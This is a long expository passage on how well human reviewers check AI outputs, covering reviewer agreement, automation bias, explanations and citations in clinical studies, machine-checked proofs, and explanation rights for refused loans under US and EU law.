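High agreement doesn't show that reviewers are right. Two pharmacists who learned the same outdated dose will both accept it. Caban gives the example of a panel that scores AI agents on conversations with simulated customers. If the simulation misrepresents people who speak African American Vernacular English, the panel can agree perfectly on scores that are wrong for real customers.

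Reviewers' mistakes can coincide even without a shared misconception, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 70% of errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss

$$0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$$

Now suppose that half the errors are easy, and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while each catches only 45% of the hard half. The average is still 70%, but both reviewers miss

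$$0.5 \times 0.05^2 + 0.5 \times 0.55^2 \approx 15\%$$

A second reviewer therefore catches fewer errors than you would expect from multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates, and nearly all the errors that both miss are hard to spot.

The assistant's answer can lead both reviewers to the same mistake. If both read the same fluent paragraph about kidneys before they look at the patient's record, they may both start from its framing and overlook the same missing fact. Automation bias would then raise their agreement while lowering their accuracy. A language model used as a judge, as in SourceCheckup, may also miss the same errors as the model it judges, especially if the two were trained on similar text.

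### Blinding and adjudication

Blinding removes information that could sway a reviewer. The hospital can have her write down her own recommendation before she sees the assistant's. It can also hide the other reviewer's verdict and mix the assistant's answers with doctors' answers so that she doesn't know which is which. Writing a recommendation first takes longer and may make her too strict with a good answer that differs from her own, but it can help her notice what the assistant left out.

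The hospital can also add outputs with known mistakes to her pile and count how many she misses. If she catches 35 of 50, her estimated detection rate is 70%, but with so few planted errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. The estimate is also reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as natural ones, which nobody can be sure of.

In adjudication, another expert, usually a more senior one, decides the cases on which reviewers disagree. It works best when she looks at something the reviewers didn't use, such as the full record or the original trials. In set A, she would read 12 outputs instead of 100. But she would miss any mistake that both reviewers accepted, so she should also read a random sample of the outputs they agreed on. In a dispute like the one between the psychiatrists, she might only add her own philosophy to theirs.

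A majority vote takes less work, but it can give the wrong answer when reviewers miss errors more often than they raise false alarms. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, a case that 14 of the 30 reviewers flagged was more than 99% likely to be a real adverse event, even though a majority had rejected it. If nine or fewer flagged a case, the chance was below 1%. These probabilities come from a statistical model that estimates the correct answer from the pattern of verdicts, and such models normally treat reviewers' mistakes as independent. If most of the reviewers had shared a misconception, the model's estimates could have reflected it.

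### More output than people can review

Expert time limits all of these methods. If a careful check takes ten minutes, one reviewer would need 50 hours for 300 checks, and two reviewers would need 100 hours between them. The 29,956 checks needed to find an error that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would take almost 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. A hospital could save time by sending only contentious outputs to a second reviewer if it could predict which ones those are. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict physicians' disagreements on HealthBench, but features of the text did little better than guessing, and medical specialty didn't help either.

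*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where output grew faster than the number of reviewers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured in pull requests. These are proposed changes to code that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

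| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total also grew. If they apply to the same periods as the growth in volume, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose by a factor of about

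$$\frac{3.1 \times 0.32}{0.11} \approx 9$$

The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. A silent approval may follow a careful reading or none, so a hospital that counted co-signed prescriptions as checks would similarly be unable to tell how many had been read carefully.

There was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the lost human reviews may rarely have caught much. Some faults may also not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects, and that they studied only one company, which had unusually generous AI budgets. They recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without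 human review.

For some work, few people can replace the best-qualified reviewers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, and managed the engineering without human help. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no signal of that kind could work.

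The authors could see this because they had spent months on the same questions, but they weren't blind. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Anonymous reviewers would have avoided this bias while probably knowing less about the question. They also disagree a good deal. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Those figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, so

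$$\kappa = \frac{0.75 - (0.25^2 + 0.75^2)}{1 - (0.25^2 + 0.75^2)} \approx 0.33$$

Random errors in peer review are easier to exploit when AI can produce papers cheaply. If reviewers wrongly accept one bad paper in 20, a developer who submits 20 bad papers has a 64% chance of getting at least one acceptance to advertise.

The agents also had an AI reviewer, which accepted none of their drafts and raised many of the points that the human experts later made. A reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts just as well, so testing whether the AI reviewer can recognise good research would require giving it some good papers too. Kappa is undefined when every verdict is a rejection, because chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides by zero. The AI reviewer also listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important.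 The experts spent part of their time deciding which objections mattered, and each review took days, which is why the study covered only two papers.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, some of this reading can be replaced. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If one specialist needed two weeks for each manuscript (an invented figure), reading them all once would take almost 28 years.

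Many of the proofs also exist in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's exact notation, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. The author can't cover a gap with "clearly" or "it is easy to see". To skip a step, an author has to write the word "sorry", which others can search for. Quartz (2026) reported that an earlier OpenAI release, with ten formalized proofs, contained no "sorry".

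Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The rest depend on human readers, and mistakes appeared quickly. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that on 7 October the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, which is a minimum because nobody could have read them all carefully in a day. Infobae also cites the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

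Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't tell whether that statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, Lean's ordinary subtraction for the counting numbers stops at zero, so it accepts a proof that

$$n - (n+1) = 0$$

for every $n$, though most readers would expect −1. A difference like this inside a definition could turn a famous open problem into an easier one that looks the same. A theorem can also depend on an assumption that is too strong, or even on assumptions that contradict each other, from which anything follows. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that a formal check doesn't establish whether a result is new or important.

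An expert therefore still has to read the formal statement, its assumptions and the definitions it uses. This may be a page or two instead of a hundred, although definitions in an advanced field can be difficult to check. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's staff helped formalize the proofs and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. This gives outsiders someone to hold to account, but the people who might have misread the problem also worked on the formal version. A blind check would be stronger. A mathematician who had not seen OpenAI's version could state the theorem in Lean, and the computer could then check whether the two statements are equivalent.

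People can accept a correctly stated, machine-checked theorem without knowing how the model found the proof, which makes it a strong example of justified reliance on a black box. But the machine check doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the result. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have thrown it away. A sound Lean proof would give him good grounds to believe such a paper's theorem, but he might learn nothing from it that helped him prove the next one.

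No program can prove that a drug recommendation is correct, because medicine has no formal definition of "the right drug for this patient". But hospital software can check parts of a recommendation, such as whether the dose is within the permitted range for the patient's weight and kidney results. It can check all 100,000 answers a year, so it would catch a type of overdose that occurs once in 10,000 answers and that a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss. Here too, someone has to check that the rule is the intended one. If a pharmacist entered the limit for healthy kidneys in the row for failing kidneys, the program would approve every dangerous dose up to that limit.

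## How explanations and citations change what people accept

People can misuse an AI system's advice by following it when it is wrong or ignoring it when it is right. An explanation or citation is useful if it makes these mistakes rarer. Asking people how much they trust the system doesn't measure this, because explanations and citations may make them more confident in every answer, including the wrong ones.

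| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| The person rejects it | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

The share of right decisions can mislead too. Suppose a system is right with probability $a$, and people choose between two options, so anyone who rejects a wrong output ends up with the right one. If an explanation makes people accept every output more often, by $d$ percentage points whether or not it is right, the share of right decisions changes by

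$$a\,d - (1-a)\,d = (2a-1)\,d$$

If a system is right 90% of the time and explanations make people accept its outputs 10 percentage points more often, whether those outputs are right or wrong, the share of correct decisions rises by 8 points. But people also catch fewer of the system's mistakes, and the explanations haven't helped them tell which outputs to doubt. This would look like a success in a study that reported only overall accuracy.

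Some studies can't detect overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes an experiment in which the researchers showed people only correct advice, a limitation they acknowledge. The experiment therefore can't distinguish explanations that inform people from those that merely persuade them.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (about 16%) as having a low risk of bias. It judged a study with 118 participants the most rigorous. In that study, explanations scored higher than LIME's on understanding, trust and satisfaction when they showed how an image would have to change to get a different output. But the participants weren't medical experts, and their questionnaire answers don't show whether they would have rejected a wrong diagnosis.

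### Explanations of right and wrong answers

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier studies where explanations had helped, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it advised, and usually more accurate than people and AI together. People could therefore improve just by agreeing with the AI more often. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%.

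Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words that LIME identified as influential. For the logic questions, it was a short argument for the AI's answer, written by one of the researchers. After screening, about 100 people remained in each group.

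People working alone on beer reviews were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Adding an explanation to the answer and confidence didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and logic questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong.

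Book reviews were an exception. Explanations made people about 5% more accurate on the reviews the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help, and so learned to rely on it less.

Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. The researchers analysed comments from about 330 people who had seen explanations. Of these, 17 said they used them for checking, and 29 said the highlighted words helped them skim the text.

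The logic questions show how an explanation can persuade without informing. The researcher condensed the arguments for right answers from a textbook, then invented arguments of the same tone and length for the wrong answers. This made it hard for people to tell from an argument's quality whether its answer was right. A language model that can write fluent reasoning for almost any answer puts its users in a similar position. But the result may not apply to experts, who weren't tested, or to explanations that look worse when the answer is wrong.

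*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Explanations in ordinary language raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, or 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, though the effect is only just distinguishable from zero. The paper also concludes that explanations did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong, because their effect on how often people followed the AI didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice. But the same result would appear if explanations made people more likely to follow right and wrong advice equally, and that would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was usually right.

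### When the explanation points to the fault

An explanation might do more good if it exposed an obvious flaw to an expert. Jabbour and co-authors tested this in a randomised study published in 2023. They gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, along with their chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each was due to see three cases with predictions from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Without any AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points:

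| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations seem to have recovered about 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. They could therefore have undone more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who recognized that these features were irrelevant could have discounted the prediction. But many may have thought the highlighting showed where the disease was, or not asked why a model looking for pneumonia would respond to bone. So even an explanation that reveals the real cause of an error may not help if readers have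 to work out for themselves that the cause is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Heat maps may add little when the AI is mostly right. The imaging review describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, then to 88.5% with the heat map. The second gain wasn't statistically significant, and it could have come from practice because the heat map always came last.

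Some results are encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. In one of those, researchers varied whether the AI's advice was right, and clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The review links good results to relevant explanations, signals of the AI's certainty and feedback on its performance. Where studies combine several of these, it is hard to attribute the results to the explanation alone.

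### Citations that nobody checks

A citation lets people check an answer, but it may also reassure those who never check. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025) tested this in March 2024 with 303 people recruited online. Each person asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences.

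Ding and colleagues randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations. Software found the citations by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer, so even the valid ones were not used to write it. Some people instead saw random citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

Answers without citations got an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five was small enough to be chance, so a single citation seems to have produced most of the increase.

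Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random. Their published figures give only weak support for this. In their statistical model, having a citation adds 0.394 points and a random citation takes off 0.268, which leaves an advantage over no citation of

$$0.394 - 0.268 \approx 0.13 \text{ points}$$

Each of the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09, so the remaining advantage could easily be due to chance. The model also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so these standard errors are probably too small. The safer conclusion is that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, but apparently no less than answers with none.

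People checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.77%). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed the web address. That would include accidental movements, and people could see the address without reading the page, so they probably read the sources for even fewer answers. People shown five citations were more likely to check at least once (59 of 101) than people shown one (24 of 96), though they also had more chances to move the mouse over a citation by accident.

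When people checked a random citation, they didn't trust the answer significantly more than one with no citation. The average rating was 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations. Glancing at an irrelevant address may have been enough to put them off. But people who checked citations tended to give lower ratings in general, and doubt may have led them to check. Seeing a random citation didn't measurably lower their trust in the chatbot's later answers.

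The experiment measured how much people trusted the answers but didn't record whether the answers were right. Higher ratings for cited answers could have been reasonable if people had learned elsewhere that cited answers are more reliable. But most people hadn't looked at the evidence, so the higher ratings can't have been a response to reading it.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

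Making people look at the evidence doesn't fully prevent false reliance on AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors who worked in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a retrieval-augmented system, with the passages it cited. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

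Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. To see how the doctors used the citations, it helps to look only at the decisions in which either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first | 93 of 121 switched to the right answer (77%) | 17 of 50 switched to the right answer (34%) |
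| CORA wrong, doctor right at first | 15 of 23 gave up the right answer (65%) | 2 of 25 gave up the right answer (8%) |

Doctors were about four times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one when no citation seemed supportive, but they changed right answers almost as readily as wrong ones when a citation seemed supportive.

The citations did contain some information. Across all these disagreements, CORA was right in 171 and the doctor in 48, so the odds were about 3.6 to 1 in CORA's favour. Where a citation seemed supportive, the odds were 121 to 23, or about 5.3 to 1. Apparent support therefore multiplied the odds by

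$$\frac{121/23}{171/48} \approx 1.5$$

This is weak evidence. If doctors could reliably distinguish passages that established an answer from passages merely about the same disease, the figure should have been much higher. Chanda and colleagues think the main problem was that doctors confused the two. They also say that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, but that is too strong, because a source may itself be wrong or out of date.

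The doctors would have scored higher by always following CORA, whose answers were right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions (calculated from the counts above and the doctors' initial scores). But a hospital keeps a doctor in charge partly to catch the system's errors. With CORA's help, the doctors as a group became more accurate but somewhat less useful as a check on it.

The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also didn't vary the citations at random, so doctors who were unsure of their first answer may have been more willing both to see support in a passage and to change their minds. The study had no group without citations or AI advice, so some of the improvement could have come from looking at each question twice. An experiment that attached good, irrelevant and contradictory passages to right and wrong answers would separate these explanations.

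Kim and co-authors found a better result for sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They first asked people to think aloud as they used a language model's answers, then ran a controlled experiment. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including wrong ones. Clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers, presumably because noticing a contradiction made people suspicious.

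Sources may have had different effects in the two experiments because some answers are easier to check against a source than others. Someone who asks when a bridge opened can compare the answer with the date on the cited page. The dermatologists had to decide whether a passage about a disease was enough to choose one diagnosis over another. This explanation is a guess, since neither experiment tested it directly.

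### Doctors who follow a language model's mistakes

Doctors are poorly placed to report whether an AI has misled them, because they can't report a wrong answer they accepted without noticing. Many still expect to notice. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, one said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Only three participants described a case in which an AI's output had come close to strongly influencing them.

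Automation bias was present in medicine before language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did best, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still misrated more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions.

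A randomised trial from 2025 found a similar problem with a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points.

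The average hides how much harm each wrong recommendation did. If the whole loss fell on the three cases with errors, it was 28 points in each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* puts the share of participants who consulted ChatGPT at about 70%. If only they were affected, their loss on those cases was

$$\frac{14.0}{0.5 \times 0.7} = 40 \text{ points}$$

But the comparison group had correct advice from ChatGPT, so part of this loss is help that the doctors with faulty advice missed. The trial doesn't show whether those doctors did worse than they would have done alone. Another simulated study, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that they might have, because wrong AI recommendations reduced the diagnostic accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals to significantly below their baseline.

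A system used in a hospital should be wrong much less often than half the time. If it were wrong in 5% of cases and each error caused the same 28-point loss, the average loss across all cases would be 1.4 points, which the benefit of correct advice could easily outweigh. But doctors might become less watchful as errors became rarer, so each error could do more harm than in the trial.

Evidence on whether AI helps doctors is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials. In one, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In another, doctors who used GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. The trial didn't show that doctors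 and AI together did better than AI alone.

Some studies in more realistic conditions found little automation bias. In a randomised trial of AI-assisted pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting a wrong AI output worsened pathologists' interpretations in 12 observations, or 0.2%. That percentage is low partly because the denominator includes observations in which the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in 2% of observations (an invented figure), pathologists would have adopted one in ten of its mistakes, which is still a far lower rate than among the radiologists who used simulated AI.

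Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, took place in working clinics. Researchers tried to identify which notes came from doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment, and did little better than chance. This is good evidence that doctors didn't copy the assessments wholesale. It is weaker evidence of what they did when the chatbot was wrong, because a few harmful changes among many ordinary notes would be hard to detect.

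### Quick and decisive checks

Checking takes effort, and people may reasonably skip it if it seldom reveals anything. Earlier experiments had mostly failed to show that explanations reduce overreliance on AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), by Vasconcelos and co-authors, found that they can, even when nothing forces people to engage with them. The paper attributes the difference to mental effort, which varies with both the task and the explanation. People have little reason to check an explanation if checking it is as hard as doing the task themselves.

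Some invented numbers show how quickly the effort adds up. Suppose the hospital assistant is wrong in 5% of its answers, and a check catches 70% of those errors. If each check takes time $t$, the average time the doctor spends for every error she catches is

$$\frac{t}{0.05 \times 0.70} \approx 29\,t$$

If each check takes ten minutes, the reviewer spends almost five hours for every error she catches. If each takes 30 seconds, she spends about 14 minutes. But speed alone isn't enough. If the quick check caught only 20% of the errors, she would spend 50 minutes for each one caught and approve the other 80%.

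The assistant's recommendation contains both kinds of claim. The doctor can confirm in seconds that the patient's kidneys are failing, but if she skims the trial cited for the claim about bleeding, she may not notice that it excluded patients with kidney failure. She could check the claim much better if the system displayed the exclusion beside it than if it only linked to the whole paper. Chanda and colleagues propose a similar system that would indicate whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject. They haven't tested it, and a language model would presumably have to make that judgement and would sometimes get it wrong.

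Doctors may also benefit from a warning without an explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors, who again had AI training and saw recommendations with planted errors in three of six cases, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three language models of other families, shown with a coloured traffic light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

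The traffic light may have helped because it was quick to read and, unlike an overall accuracy figure, changed from case to case. The trial can't confirm this, since the doctors in that half saw both the light and an accuracy figure. The result may also overstate the benefit, because researchers planted the errors, and these may have been easier for other models to detect than mistakes that language models tend to share. If the models shared a mistake, the light could be green, which would give the doctor another reason to accept the mistake.

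People can doubt an AI's answer without knowing what to do instead. Bansal and colleagues tested an adaptive explanation, which gave reasons for the AI's answer when the AI was confident and for the two most likely answers when it wasn't. People agreed less often with the answers the AI was unsure of, as the researchers had hoped, but their final accuracy didn't significantly improve. People who rejected the AI's answer to a logic question still had to solve the question themselves.

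Bansal and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's, as in a blinded spot-check. The dermatologists answered first and still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. But their first answers left a record of each disagreement, so a hospital could send those cases for adjudication.

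## What the law requires and what affected people are owed

A doctor can check an AI system's advice against the patient's record and her own training, and reject it, but the people affected by an AI decision usually can't. A bank customer, for example, doesn't see a model's output before the bank acts on it. The loan officer wants to know how reliable the score is, while the customer wants to know why the bank refused her a loan and what she can do about it.

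### A refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because a model gave her a low score. When she asks why, the bank sends her the page of its lending policy that requires staff to refuse anyone who scores below 0.65, and an independent report showing that the model is right 98% of the time. The policy supports the refusal, and the report is accurate. But a credit agency has recorded someone else's missed payment under her name. Neither document mentions that missed payments affected her score, so she has no reason to check her credit record for one.

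The 98% is also less reassuring for her than for the bank. Imagine 10,000 applicants, of whom 300 wouldn't repay a loan:

| | Bank lends | Bank refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant would repay | 9,625 | 75 |
| Applicant wouldn't repay | 125 | 175 |

The model is right about 9,800 applicants, or 98%. But among the 250 people it refuses, the share who would have repaid is

$$\frac{75}{250} = 30\%$$

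If 97% of applicants would repay their loans, a bank that lent to everyone would be right 97% of the time. A real bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its accuracy figure may come mostly from people who got loans.

If the bank had told the applicant that a missed payment made the difference, she could have sent her statements to show that the payment wasn't hers. If it was hers, she could have argued that it shouldn't count, perhaps because she was disputing the bill at the time.

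The bank can find out which entries mattered by deleting them from a copy of her record and running the model again, as the hospital could with the kidney results. It also has to try changing several entries at once. Suppose her record contains two errors that each lower her score by 0.10, from 0.70 to 0.50 in total. Correcting only one raises the score to 0.60, which isn't enough to change the decision, so a bank that changed one entry at a time would wrongly conclude that neither error mattered.

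The reason a bank gives for refusing a loan also has to be faithful, meaning that it contributed to the decision. The borrower wants to overturn that particular refusal. If the bank gives her a plausible reason that played no part in it, she may spend months paying off a debt and then be refused again because of the false entry that caused the first refusal. A sound medical reason, by contrast, can justify a prescription even if the model never used it, because the doctor and the patient want the right drug.

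### Contestability and public reason

Contestability is the ability to challenge a decision and have someone change it if it is wrong. A right to challenge a decision is much less useful to people who don't know the reasons for it. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), on the website of Austria's Sozialministerium, notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

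Individual explanations are less useful for exposing discrimination. A borrower who learns that her postcode counted against her can't tell from this whether the model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. Testing for that means comparing the outcomes of many applicants, which auditors can do without explaining any single refusal.

The argument from public reason is about more than correcting mistakes. Public reason is the idea, best known from the political philosopher John Rawls, that people who exercise power over others should justify it with reasons those others could reasonably accept, whatever their religion or way of life. A borrower refused a loan because of heavy debts could accept that they make her less likely to repay, even if the refusal disappoints her. Suppose instead that the model lowers her score because she applied at three in the morning, and that night-time applicants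 do repay less often. She could still reasonably object to losing a loan over that, but an accuracy figure wouldn't reveal that the model used the time of day.

Rawls was mainly concerned with constitutions and basic justice, so his idea doesn't obviously bind a private bank choosing its customers. It applies more naturally to a court or a benefits office. The argument is still fairly strong for credit, because people need loans to buy homes and several lenders may rely on the same scoring company. But it mostly supports disclosing which factors a model may use, which a bank could do without explaining individual refusals.

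### Tested procedures and human appeal

Supporters of the Validation View can reply that good procedures protect people better than explanations do. The bank could test the model on different groups of applicants, let outsiders audit it, and let everyone it refuses appeal to a loan officer who can reverse the decision. The officer wouldn't need to know why the model refused, because she would read the applicant's payslips and bank statements and make her own decision. If she refused too, she could give her own reasons. This would satisfy Buijsman, who wants an explanation of the decision and not of the model's output.

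How well this works depends on who appeals. Of the 75 people who were wrongly refused in the example, suppose that one in five appeals and the officer corrects 60% of those cases. The number who get their loans is

$$75 \times 0.20 \times 0.60 = 9$$

People who don't know what went wrong are probably less likely to appeal, and they can't tell what evidence to bring. An officer who relies on the same faulty credit record will repeat the mistake, and one who sees the model's score first may defer to it.

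A bank could do better by having an officer review every refusal using the original documents, without seeing the score. At half an hour each, the 250 refusals would take 125 hours. These reviews would help people who never complain, including those who would have misread an explanation. They would work less well for tasks at which people are much worse than the model, such as spotting unusual patterns of fraud.

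The reply therefore refutes the claim that someone must explain how the model works. But the borrower still needs reasons, because she has to know what to bring to an appeal, and a fair appeal ends with the officer giving reasons. She is owed an account of the facts that decided her case, which could come from a person or from a test of the model.

### Credit refusals in the United States

American law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons. The lender can include it with the refusal or tell her that she may ask for it. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just cite its internal standards or policies, or state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The page of lending policy would therefore not satisfy the law, and the accuracy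 report wouldn't help. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision.

The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, which amounts to requiring faithfulness. But the reasons can be brief. The lender needn't say how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

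Lenders also have some choice about which reasons to name. For a scoring system, the commentary lets them look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. They can use the average of all applicants or of those who only just passed. In this invented example, the two comparisons give different answers:

| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
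|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Payment history | 15 | 22 | 28 |

Compared with all applicants, she falls 10 points short on income and 7 on payment history, so income is the main reason. Compared with those who just passed, she falls 4 points short on income and 13 on payment history. If the lender named only the main reason, only the second comparison would lead her to the false record of a missed payment. When a lender has used a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute errors in it, so she could find the false entry even if the lender had named only income.

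In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, said that lenders can't use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. The agency can withdraw that guidance, but the duty to give reasons is in the Act itself, so only Congress can repeal it.

### Rights to explanation in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone if the effects are legal or similarly significant. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When relying on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also gives the person a right to "meaningful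 information about the logic involved".

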